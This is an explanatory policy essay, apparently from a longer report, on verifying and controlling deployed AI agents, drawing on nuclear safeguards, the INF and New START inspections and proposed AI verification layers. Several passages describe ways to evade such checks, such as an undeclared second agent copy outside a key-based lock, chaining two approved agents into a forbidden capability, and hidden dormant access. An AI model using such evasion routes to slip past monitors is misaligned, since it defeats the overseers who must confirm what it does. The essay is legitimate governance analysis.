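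The understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen in November 2026 could be much broader. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In the same interview, he said no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks includes the agreement, so outsiders cannot check which version the presidents accepted.

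The cyber case depends on this difference. If the understanding covers any military decision, a person has to take part in choosing the four servers, though the ministry could claim that the officer's earlier order was enough. If it covers only major operations, the agent can probably go ahead. Requiring involvement is also weaker than requiring control, because an officer who presses a button without reading the request is still involved. The grid controller belongs to a civilian company, so neither version covers it.

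### Locks that need several keys

A technical lock can enforce a limit that a promise cannot. The best-known precedent is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents a nuclear weapon from being armed until someone enters the right code. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered these locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, some of which allied forces would have used in a war. The allies could ready the aircraft or missile, but they still needed a code from the Americans. Britain's Thor missiles had used two physical keys, one held by a British officer to launch the missile and the other held by an American officer to arm the warhead.

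Cryptographers can divide a digital key among more parties. In a method that Adi Shamir published in 1979, the key is the height at which a line crosses the vertical axis. If the line is y = 7 + 3x, the key is 7, and three states could each receive one of the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two states can draw the line and find the key, but one state alone cannot, because a line can be drawn from its point to any possible key. Real systems use remainders after division by a large prime number, so that a single point reveals nothing about the key. To require k states instead of two, they replace the line with a curve of degree k − 1.

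In the cyber case, the gateway that controls the agent's foreign connections could require a new key every day, issued jointly by any two of three chosen states. They would issue it in the morning, so this step would not delay a pursuit. If each state is available on 90 percent of days, at least two will be available on about 97 percent of days, while all three will be available on only 73 percent. Without the key, the agent could still defend the ministry's own network. The grid controller could use the same method, with the old relays taking over whenever a key expired.

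The lock controls when an agent may operate abroad, but not how well it chooses its targets. A valid key therefore would not have saved the clinic. Software is also much easier to copy than a nuclear weapon, so a ministry that found the lock inconvenient could run a second copy of its agent through another connection.

Militaries also have a motive to weaken locks that might slow them down. Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer, said that the Air Force had for years set the unlock code for its Minuteman nuclear missiles to eight zeros, so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force denied it.

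## What nuclear safeguards offer as a model

A ministry that ran a second copy of its agent outside the lock would break the terms of its approval, and the other member states would need a way to find out. The obvious model is the nuclear safeguards system of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has worked on an industrial scale for decades, even among states that distrust each other, but the IAEA cannot refuse a state permission to build or run anything. The best-known plan for an international body with that power was proposed in 1946 and never adopted.

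### From declaration to report

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 obliges every member without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all the nuclear material it uses for peaceful purposes. The procedure has six steps:

1. The state declares its nuclear facilities, their designs and all the nuclear material in them, and then reports every change.
2. The operator of each facility keeps accounts of the material, measures the stock regularly and compares it with the books.
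3. Inspectors seal containers and equipment and install cameras, so that they can tell later whether anyone moved material while they were away.
4. On their visits, inspectors compare the books with the state's reports, measure samples, check the seals and confirm that the building still matches its declared design.
5. Analysts in Vienna combine these results with satellite images and other information, and the agency draws a yearly conclusion about each state.
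6. The director general reports to the Board of Governors, a group of 35 states that can find a country in breach and refer it to the UN Security Council.

IAEA training slides describe accounting as the basic method and treat seals and cameras as a complement to it. The accounting rests on one equation:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a fuel factory starts the year with 500 kg of uranium, receives 2,000 kg and ships 1,900 kg. It should have 600 kg left. If the count finds 597 kg, 3 kg are missing. That doesn't necessarily mean theft, because instruments are imprecise and some material sticks to pipes. Inspectors become suspicious when the gap is larger than these causes can explain.

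Inspectors don't have to open every container. If a thief has emptied 10 of 100 containers, inspectors who measure 20 at random will find at least one empty container about 90 percent of the time.

Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, told the Security Council in October 2026 that inspectors had spent more than 14,000 days in the field the year before, at more than 1,400 facilities and other locations, and that the agency had reached conclusions about 179 states, according to Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026). The average was about ten days per site. An older IAEA bulletin put the core group of travelling inspectors at about 275 people, so routine inspection of this kind does not need a huge staff.

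### How much material, and how soon

The agency measures its task in significant quantities. One significant quantity is roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive, including what it would waste in the process. About 250,000 of them are under safeguards, according to Shorouk News' *الوكالة الدولية للطاقة الذرية*, an Egyptian report on Grossi's briefing. The agency also sets goals for how quickly it should detect the loss of one:

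| Material | Significant quantity | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Fresh highly enriched uranium (at least 20 percent uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium still inside spent fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium (less than 20 percent uranium-235) | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

The goals roughly follow the time a state would need to turn each material into a weapon. Separated plutonium is nearly ready for use, whereas low-enriched uranium needs much more enrichment.

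Accounting alone cannot always meet these standards. If a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it with a 1 percent error, its records could be off by 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. At such plants the agency relies more on cameras, automatic instruments and frequent checks.

For an AI agent, both numbers would be hard to set. There is no minimum amount, because one copy is enough to shut down the clinic's server. A detection goal is useful only if some time passes between the violation and the harm, and the military agent in the cyber case finished in eleven minutes. Inspectors could discover the violation later and perhaps deter another one. The grid controller leaves more time, because engineers would have to connect it to a forbidden switch before it could do any damage, and inspectors might notice the new wiring before the next emergency.

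### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq belonged to the NPT and accepted regular inspections in the 1980s. Inspectors visited the declared parts of the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad while Iraqi scientists worked on enrichment in other buildings of the same complex. The agency discovered how large the programme was only after the Gulf War of 1991, when the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers. Iraq's declared material had mostly been in order. The inspectors had checked the accuracy of Iraq's declaration, but had little means of finding out whether it left anything out.

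The Board of Governors responded in 1997 with the Model Additional Protocol, an agreement that states can add to their existing safeguards. A state that accepts it must also declare uranium mines, research on the nuclear fuel cycle and the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges, even where no nuclear material is present. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already at the site. They can also wipe surfaces to collect microscopic particles left by enrichment, which a laboratory can identify years later.

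The protocol is voluntary, and 140 were in force among 189 states with safeguards agreements, according to an IAEA factsheet. Even with better tools, hidden work can take a long time to expose. In September 2026, Grossi reported that Syria's former government had been building a reactor configured to produce material for possible use in weapons, according to The New Indian Express's *Nuclear power could more than triple by 2060, UN agency says*. Whether it had done so had been an open question for nearly two decades.

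A ministry with a second, undeclared agent would present the same problem as Iraq did. The declared agent could pass every inspection while the undeclared one ran in the next building. The undeclared agent would not need a mine, centrifuges or a special building.

### Iran since June 2025

On 12 June 2025 Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) planned to visit it the next day. Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June, later joined by the United States, and the visit never took place. By November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

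Iran could have told the IAEA about the plant much earlier. A rule called modified Code 3.1 requires a state to provide design information as soon as it decides to build a facility. Iran had stopped applying the rule, which the IAEA considers a breach of Iran's legal obligations.

Before the war, inspectors had also been checking a stockpile of about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent, compared with about 90 percent for weapons-grade uranium. The stockpile contains 264 kg of uranium-235, or about ten and a half significant quantities at 25 kg each. The agency's guidelines call for monthly checks of such material (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026), so inspectors had missed about 17 checks by mid-November 2026. They sealed the uranium on their last visit but cannot confirm that the seals are intact, Grossi said in a report by UN Geneva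 (2026).

The agency withdrew all its inspectors from Iran by the end of June 2025, and routine inspections have not resumed. But in November 2025 Grossi told the Board that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities, according to an IAEA statement (2025). A second war began on 28 February 2026. By mid-September the agency had done no checks on the ground for more than six months, except at the Bushehr nuclear power plant in June, according to Shafaq News' *IAEA's Grossi urges diplomacy, inspections with Iran* (2026). Inspectors have since returned to Bushehr, but the reactor there runs on low-enriched Russian fuel, and checks there provide no information about the missing stockpile.

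Remote monitoring has shown no sign that Iran is rebuilding the bombed sites, Grossi told the Security Council, but the agency cannot verify that Iran has not diverted any material, according to Arab News' *No sign Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites*.

Iran says that talks about inspections cannot resume while the American president threatens to attack its nuclear sites. The Associated Press reports that Iran has also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme and asked the International Atomic Energy Agency to keep its work confidential. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, replies that no state can suspend its legal obligations on its own. He is right about the law, but a government that expects to be bombed has an obvious reason not to reveal where its uranium is. A military that had to declare its cyber agent to a board that included its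 rivals would have a similar worry.

Diplomats know from earlier inspections how much uranium Iran had just before the war. Uranium-235 lasts for hundreds of millions of years, so that figure remains a starting point for any new count. A record of an AI agent would go out of date much sooner if its supplier replaced the model every month.

### Inspectors cannot refuse permission

Iran began enriching uranium to 60 percent in April 2021. A 2015 agreement with six major powers had capped enrichment at 3.67 percent, but the United States left it in 2018 and Iran then gradually stopped observing its limits. Iran's safeguards agreement set no cap. Inspectors therefore measured the new material and reported it to the Board, but could not forbid further enrichment. In a study of how safeguards have developed, Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) call safeguards "essentially a verification system".

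The agency's 1956 statute gave it a limited licensing power. When the agency supports a nuclear project, it may examine the design of a reactor and approve it only if the reactor will not serve a military purpose. The safeguards agreements that states later signed under the NPT let inspectors examine the designs of the states' own facilities to plan inspections, but do not give the agency the power to approve those designs.

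Safeguards also treat states unequally. The NPT does not oblige the five nuclear-weapon states it recognises (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) to accept safeguards. They have signed voluntary offer agreements, one of the three types of safeguards agreement that Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* describes. Each of the five decides which civilian facilities to offer, and the IAEA chooses which of those to inspect. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty and accept safeguards only on particular facilities or material. North Korea, which announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003, has no IAEA inspectors.

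A faithful copy of this system would fit the cyber case poorly. The United States and China, whose companies build the strongest models, could each leave their military agents off the list. A smaller country would have to declare its agents but could deploy them without anyone's consent, as long as the declaration was accurate. In the grid case, inspectors could confirm that the controller matched its description, but the neighbours would have no right to object to it.

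### The licensing plan of 1946

In March 1946 an American committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, published a plan that went much further than inspection. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, led the consultants who wrote it, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer most influenced its technical ideas. Under the plan, an international Atomic Development Authority would control the world's uranium and thorium. It would run everything that could lead directly to a bomb, such as enrichment plants, and license individual countries to do safer work, such as running research reactors.

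The consultants did not trust inspection alone. If every country could enrich uranium and merely promised not to make bombs, inspectors would have to guess each government's intentions. Under the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, a national enrichment plant would be a violation whatever its stated purpose. But the plan also relied on "denaturing" nuclear fuel, which meant mixing in other isotopes to make it hard to use in a weapon, and the consultants overestimated how much protection this would give.

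Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed as his negotiator, presented a revised version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council be able to veto it. Five days later the Soviet Union proposed instead that states ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, before any system of control was ready. The Americans wanted to keep their bombs until the controls worked. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

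*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) summarises how scholars explain the failure of the Baruch Plan. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) blame growing Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, too much secrecy and American domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues stress that Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. That suspicion was reasonable, since the Soviet Union would have had to stop its research and admit a foreign authority while the United States still had bombs and the knowledge to build more. A fairer plan might have failed too, because in August 1945 Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb.

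The consultants' main idea still looks useful for AI. An approval regime can make the unapproved act itself the violation, so nobody has to judge intentions. The four grid states could forbid anyone to connect an unapproved AI controller to a cross-border switch, and an engineer could check compliance by inspecting the wiring. But Baruch's proposed order of steps would cause trouble again. If states that already had military agents could keep using them without review while newcomers had to apply, the newcomers would have good reason to call the regime a monopoly.

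### Comparing uranium with software

A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are very hard to make. Nuclear accounting also depends on stolen material leaving a shortage. If the ministry copies its agent, the original stays where it was, so a count of agents would not reveal the copy. Some proposals therefore count the advanced chips that AI runs on. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes licences and caps for the computing power used to train models. That might limit who can build the strongest models, but a trained agent needs far fewer chips and could go on attacking servers under such a cap.

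Nuclear activity also leaves physical signs. The material emits radiation, reactors give off heat, and enrichment leaves detectable particles. An agent's file looks like any other large file on a disk, and nobody can detect it from outside the building. In the grid case, the neighbours have their own physical evidence, because their instruments record the frequency and the power flow across the link many times a second. They could compare those readings with the controller's log without entering the company's control room. The clinic's country might find traces in its server records, but it might not be able to tell which government's agent left them.

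Most nuclear facilities are large, take years to build and stay in one place, so inspectors can compare them with their drawings and seal their doors. A grid control room is similar, and design checks and seals would work there with little change. But a military can move its AI agent to another data centre in minutes, which would make these methods harder to apply.

In return for inspection, NPT members get help with peaceful nuclear technology, such as power and cancer treatment, and a promise from the nuclear-weapon states to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Hatz describes a similar idea for AI, O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024), in which participating states regulate their most capable AI, share its benefits widely and restrict supplies to states that stay out. This might attract countries with no strong models of their own. It would mean little to a military that already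 has a capable agent, but such a military might value permission to pursue intruders into other members' networks. The four grid states already gain from sharing reserve power, and could make that benefit depend on compliance.

The easiest objection for critics to raise is that AI involves far more actors. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and most of the 1,400 inspected locations belong to governments or licensed companies. Anthropic's reports on misuse show that AI attack methods have already spread from state services to individuals. However, an approval regime would not have to inspect everyone who uses them. Criminals would not apply for permission, just as terrorists do not sign the NPT, and police would still have to deal with them. A regime limited to government cyber agents and large grid controllers might have a few hundred deployments to check, well below the number of locations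 nuclear inspectors cover. Hidden copies would still be a far bigger problem than the number of declared deployments.

### What the 2025 review found

Hatz reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most of those that discuss an "IAEA for AI" stress its limits. They point to the IAEA's trouble with enforcement, the difficulty of monitoring software, the speed of AI development, the role of private companies and the lack of a shared sense of danger like the one that followed the bombing of Hiroshima. Many conclude that no single institution should serve as a template, and several propose combining features of the IAEA and other bodies, such as those that govern aviation.

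Hatz nevertheless defends the comparison, because a precedent can be useful without being similar. Researchers can draw on nuclear history for precise concepts of rivalry and deterrence, and for warnings about designs that are likely to fail. Ambitious ideas are also easier to discuss because governments seriously considered international control of atomic energy in 1946. Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024), for example, have revived the Acheson-Lilienthal idea for AI and other emerging technologies.

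Baker (2023) studied how nuclear arms agreements have been verified and concluded that verifying AI agreements might become about as manageable if inspectors focused on chips and governments developed the technical methods early enough. This is encouraging for rules about training large models, but it helps much less with the orders an officer gives to an agent already in service.

The review can't show that nuclear safeguards are a better model than aviation or medicine. Hatz included only works that draw on the nuclear domain and make recommendations for AI, so most were presumably written by people who already thought the comparison worthwhile. The cautionary lessons hold up better because they don't depend on a close similarity between nuclear technology and AI. One concerns timing. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the NPT became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable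 to each other's weapons and each gained from stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. They see no such common interest between the major AI powers yet. If they are right, the four grid states could start now, since a blackout would hurt them all, while rivals with military agents might wait until an accident frightened them both.

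## What arms-control inspections teach about secrecy

Two rivals can both want an arms-control agreement and still fail to reach one because each would have to let in the other's inspectors. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this is the main obstacle to arms control.

### Enough transparency, but not too much

Their argument has six steps:

1. Arming is expensive, so two rivals would both gain if they settled their disputes without it.
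2. Each is tempted to arm in secret, so a deal lasts only if the other side would probably notice.
3. Spies and satellites can watch some weapons from outside. For the rest, the host has to let inspectors in.
4. Inspectors see more than they came for, such as a base's weak points or other weapons.
5. If they would learn enough to make an attack attractive, the host refuses to admit them.
6. A deal therefore needs inspections thorough enough to expose cheating but limited enough to be safe for the host. For many weapons, no such level exists.

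A simplified version of their model shows how this can happen. Suppose a deal is worth 10 points to a state and a secret weapon would be worth 50. Each attempt to build the weapon subtracts 1 point and succeeds 10 percent of the time, so cheating gains 4 points on average (0.1 × 50 − 1), before counting the possible loss of the deal. The state loses the deal if the attempt succeeds, because the weapon then becomes known, or if inspectors catch the attempt first. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of losing the deal reaches 40 percent, which means inspectors have to catch a third of the unsuccessful attempts. If attempts succeed 20 percent of the time, inspectors have to catch 87.5 percent of the unsuccessful ones. If any inspection good enough to catch more than 60 percent would also show the other side how to attack, a deal is possible at the 10 percent success rate but not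 at 20 percent.

The theory predicts few arms-control agreements because most weapons are hard to monitor from outside, and inspecting them up close would usually risk exposing other secrets. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but not aircraft or armies. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how few military supplies it had.

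Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them after sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the office that both hid weapons work and protected him. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

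Coe and Vaynman chose the cases they studied, so they can't show how many other negotiations failed for this reason. In their model, if inspectors could learn only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. The treaties that worked best had inspections that came close to this.

### Inspectors at the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Americans first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised they could not accept Soviet inspectors in their own most secret factories. The final treaty limited inspectors to listed sites. Each side could make 20 short-notice visits a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for another five, according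 to the On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994).

The hardest problem was a missile factory at Votkinsk, in the Ural Mountains. It had assembled the SS-20, which the INF Treaty banned, and still assembled the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The two had similar first stages and travelled in similar canisters and railcars, but the second stage of the SS-25 was 20 centimetres longer. *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* describes how up to 30 American inspectors lived outside the factory and watched its gates around the clock, but never went in. They weighed and measured any railcar large enough to hold a banned missile, and used an imaging device to measure the missile inside. Eight times a year, they could choose a canister and have it opened. Soviet inspectors had similar rights at a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah.

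*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes another tool, a detector that distinguished the two missiles by the neutrons from their warheads.

By June 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*. Soviet leaders had become less worried about inspections. They concluded that their generals mainly wanted to hide waste and incompetence, and that exposing these would be embarrassing but would not help an enemy much.

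The inspection rights ended in May 2001, but the ban continued. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, and in 2019 it withdrew from the treaty. Russia denied the charge. According to American intelligence, Russia had tested the missile over long distances from a fixed launcher and over short distances from a mobile one. Each test was legal, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a banned range. A ministry could do something similar with AI by getting one agent approved to trace intruders and another to test the ministry's own servers, then connecting the two.

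### Counting warheads under a cover

New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia that took effect in 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. The two governments exchanged data twice a year and notified each other when missiles moved. Each could make 18 short-notice inspections a year, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. In ten of these, inspectors could pick one missile and count its warheads. The host could cover the warheads to keep their design secret, as long as inspectors could still count them. If a country had overloaded one missile in ten, ten random checks would have had about a 65 percent chance of finding at least one overloaded missile (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

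The United States and Russia had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 21,727 notifications under New START by early 2021, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance*. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia refused an American inspection in August 2022 and suspended the treaty in February 2023, and both sides then stopped sharing data.

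The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) shows that after the United States lost inspections and data, it could use intelligence to rule out a large Russian violation but not a small one. It was highly confident that Russia had not gone far over the warhead limit in 2024, but thought Russia might have exceeded it by a few warheads for part of the year. Being unable to rule out a small violation would matter more in the cyber case, where one extra agent is enough to do harm.

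The two largest nuclear powers, the United States and Russia, currently have no inspections of each other's arsenals that an AI regime could build on. New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to keep to the main limits for another year, but without verification, and the United States did not reply. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, the American, Chinese and Russian presidents promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). On 5 December the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said he did not think returning to the old treaties would be useful, Interfax reported. He said that Washington wanted China in any new talks but would not include Britain and France.

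### Managed access, and a treaty without inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, goes further than either missile treaty. Its challenge inspections can cover any site in a member's territory, including sites the member never declared. The member can't refuse an inspection, but it can protect its secrets through managed access. It may remove documents, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical tests to checking whether a banned substance is present. It may let inspectors choose a random sample of rooms instead of opening all of them. If it keeps inspectors away from something, it has to make every reasonable effort to show in another way that it is complying.

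Managed access would suit a ministry's server room, but the timetable would be too slow. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach the country, and can then take up to 108 hours to let them into the site. In the meantime, the inspectors can watch the exits for vehicles. That makes it hard to clear out a chemical plant, but an administrator can delete an AI agent in seconds. An AI regime would need tamper-proof logs so that inspectors could see what had happened before they arrived.

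No state has demanded a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The accuser might have to reveal its intelligence sources, and would be embarrassed if the inspectors found nothing. The accused could also retaliate by demanding an inspection in return. After a nerve agent poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury in 2018, Britain asked the convention's inspectorate to identify the poison but did not demand an inspection in Russia. The threat of a challenge may still have deterred some violations, though nobody can measure that. Routine inspections have a clearer record, since inspectors have confirmed the destruction of all the stockpiles members declared, more than 72,000 tonnes.

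The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification system. After joining it, the Soviet Union secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, and Western governments learned its full scale only after scientists began defecting in 1989. In 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's laboratories. They visited civilian sites but never agreed on access to military ones.

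Members of the convention spent more than six years negotiating an inspection protocol, which the United States rejected in July 2001. The United States argued that inspections would not catch cheats but would expose its defence research and its drug companies' secrets. This objection fits both of Coe and Vaynman's conditions. Biological weapons work is small in scale and looks like ordinary medical research, so inspectors would have to look very closely, and the sites they would search contain valuable secrets.

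### Checks that answer only yes or no

For warhead inspections, engineers have designed equipment that hides the measurement from the inspector. An information barrier is a sealed device between the radiation detector and the inspector. The detector might record a warhead's full radiation spectrum, which would reveal details of its design. The barrier compares the spectrum with agreed criteria, such as a minimum amount of plutonium, and turns on a green or a red light.

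The host fears that such a device secretly stores the spectrum, and the inspectors fear that the host has rigged it to show a green light. One solution is to build several identical devices together. The inspectors choose one at random for the measurement and take another apart to inspect it.

In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a method that avoids recording the secret. It is a zero-knowledge check, which proves that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Inspectors fire neutrons through a warhead and count how many come out at each point on the other side. Suppose 300 should pass through a real warhead at one point. The host secretly loads the detector there with 700 counts beforehand, and loads every other point with the number needed to bring its total to 1,000. With a real warhead, the inspectors see the same total everywhere, apart from random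 noise, and learn nothing about the design. A fake that lets 350 neutrons through at the first point would produce a total of 1,050 there.

The host could cheat by loading the detectors to match a fake. It therefore has to prepare two sets, and the inspectors choose which one to use on the suspect warhead and which to use on a warhead they know is real. A dishonest host escapes detection at most half the time in a single round, and its chance of escaping through five rounds is about 3 percent. Researchers tested a version of the method in 2016 on metal cubes, not on warheads.

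Fujimoto and Benz warn that AI has no equivalent of the neutron count. No measurement of a model can show in advance whether it will cause harm. But inspectors could still use information barriers to check simpler things, such as whether two copies of an agent are identical. A computer can calculate a short fingerprint from each file and compare the fingerprints, which is much easier than comparing warheads.

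### What the military agent would give away

A military can let inspectors count the warheads on a missile and still use the missile. Revealing an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a software flaw, can make it useless because the software's maker can then repair the flaw. An inspector who learned how an AI agent breaks into servers could warn the maker or give the method to their own government to use.

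The American National Security Agency lost a valuable Windows exploit through disclosure, although the cause was a theft and not an inspection. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit a month later. In May, criminals used it in the WannaCry attack on unpatched computers, which disrupted about a third of the health service trusts in England.

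An agent that finds new flaws by itself would lose less if one exploit were disclosed. Its owner would worry more about someone copying the agent, because a rival with a copy could use it or practise evading it.

AI agents require unusually extensive inspection because they are so easy to copy and hide. Coe and Vaynman mention cyber weapons as harder to limit than warships. By their reasoning, a treaty restricting which hacking tools a military may own would almost certainly fail.

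The grid case is much easier. Operators in continental Europe already exchange network models, planned power flows and expected outages, because they need this information to run a shared grid safely. The controller belongs to a civilian company, and its neighbours would gain little by harming a network they depend on. The company might still want to keep some commercial data private, and all four states should keep secret the exact sensor readings that make the controller open the link, since a saboteur could fake them. A confidentiality agreement among the operators' engineers could cover both.

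### Which questions inspectors could ask

The table applies these methods to the military agent whose standing authorisation covers up to ten machines and one hour per operation, in countries that have agreed.

| Question | How to answer it | What the ministry reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Is this copy identical to the approved one? | Compare fingerprints | Almost nothing |
| Did it stay within ten machines and one hour? | A sealed program reads the gateway's log and answers yes or no | Almost nothing |
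| Did it enter only countries that had agreed? | The same program checks each address | Almost nothing, if the location data are reliable |
| Did it delete files or shut down a machine? | Compare the agent's log with the server's own records | Some of its activity on that server |
| Did it stop when it could not tell who used a machine? | Examine what it knew and how it decided | Part of its method for identifying intruders |
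| How did it break in? | Examine the exploit | The secret itself |
| Does the ministry have a second, undeclared agent? | Search its other computers and connections | Possibly a great deal |

The first three answers cover much of what a board would need to know after granting permission. The fifth is harder, but evaluators could test the agent on invented servers and report only how often it stopped.

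The last question is the biggest gap, because an information barrier can examine only what the host presents. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out ways to find undeclared AI work without exposing models or data, but its methods are for projects that use thousands of AI chips for months, not for a single agent.

Supporters of an approval regime can reply to the secrecy objection that limits on targets and effects require much less disclosure than limits on tools. If an agent may contact only ten machines, inspectors can watch the ministry's gateway, as the Americans watched the gate at Votkinsk, without looking at any exploit. This is a good reason for approvals to specify where an agent may go and what it may do there. The addresses are also sensitive, because they would tell a rival which of its operations the ministry had discovered, so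 inspectors should see only the program's answers.

The comparison with Votkinsk also shows the weakness of this reply, because a missile needed a railcar, whereas an agent can leave through any internet connection or on a memory stick. Inspectors at one gateway would miss an agent sent through another. The affected state could fill part of that gap, without access to the ministry, by checking its own servers for visits that the ministry did not report. That would work for the clinic, which noticed when its appointment system went down. Dormant access in a power company's network would be much harder to find, because nothing stops working and the company may not know what to look for. The ministry could tell the company what to look for, but that would reveal how its agent hides.

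## How deployed AI systems could be checked

Once a board has approved an AI system, its inspectors have to confirm that the system is running as approved and look for anything unapproved running elsewhere. Baker and colleagues divide each of these jobs in two. By their scheme, a ministry in the cyber case could cheat in four ways:

- It could declare the approved agent but run a different version.
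- It could declare its agent's work honestly and hope that nobody notices a broken rule.
- It could run a second agent on machines the inspectors know about.
- It could run a second agent on machines they have never heard of.

A ministry that wants to cheat will choose the method inspectors are least likely to detect, so excellent checks against the first three methods do little good if the fourth is easy to hide.

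### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues describe six kinds of evidence that inspectors could combine. They call these "layers" because each could in principle be enough on its own and make up for failures in the others.

| Layer | What it observes | What it needs | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The software, model and data a chip uses | A protected secret key and start-up software that nobody can alter unnoticed | Common in new chips, but probably too weak to stop a government |
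| Network taps | Data passing between chips or servers | Devices that both sides have examined, and redesigned hardware for the strongest version | Needs research and manufacturing |
| Analog sensors | Power use, temperature and other physical signals | Sensors in the data centre and trusted computers that rerun some of the declared work | Needs research and manufacturing |
| Whistleblowers | What employees know | Regular private contact with inspectors, and protection from reprisals | Could start soon |
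| Interviews | Contradictions between employees' accounts | A right to question staff on agreed topics | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Intercepted messages, computer systems and human sources | A capable intelligence service, but not the host's cooperation | Already in use |

Features built into the chip give the most detailed view, but they rely on the chip to report on its own work. Security features like these have a poor record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. Inspectors could not repair a flaw in the hardware itself, and replacing four million Nvidia H100 AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Taps and sensors are separate devices, so engineers could add them to existing machines and replace them more cheaply.

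The three layers that depend on people work best when many people know about a violation. OpenAI credited 287 of its own contributors for GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 for Gemini. If each person who knows about a violation has a 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 94 percent with 287 people and 11 percent with the dozen who might run a finished cyber agent. The chance with a dozen would probably be even lower in practice, because a ministry would pick them for their loyalty.

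### What inspectors could use now

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, found that most of the methods they examined needed years of research, but that giving inspectors more access can often make up for the lack of better devices. For example, chips that report their own location would need stronger security, but inspectors could visit a data centre now, count the chips and install cameras, although the host would have to give up more secrecy.

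*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 mechanisms and reached a similar result. Of the six for verifying compliance, only physical inspection is fully deployable now. Meters inside chips that count their calculations would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. Inspectors can do some of their work remotely. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates live video tours, in which the auditor directs the camera, as relatively established.

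Ansari recommends hardware that reveals tampering rather than hardware that nobody can break. A government laboratory could open and alter a few chips, but altering thousands would be too expensive. That reasoning works for rules on training, where a violation takes thousands of chips, but not in the cyber case, where altering a few may be enough.

### Training takes thousands of chips, an agent may take eight

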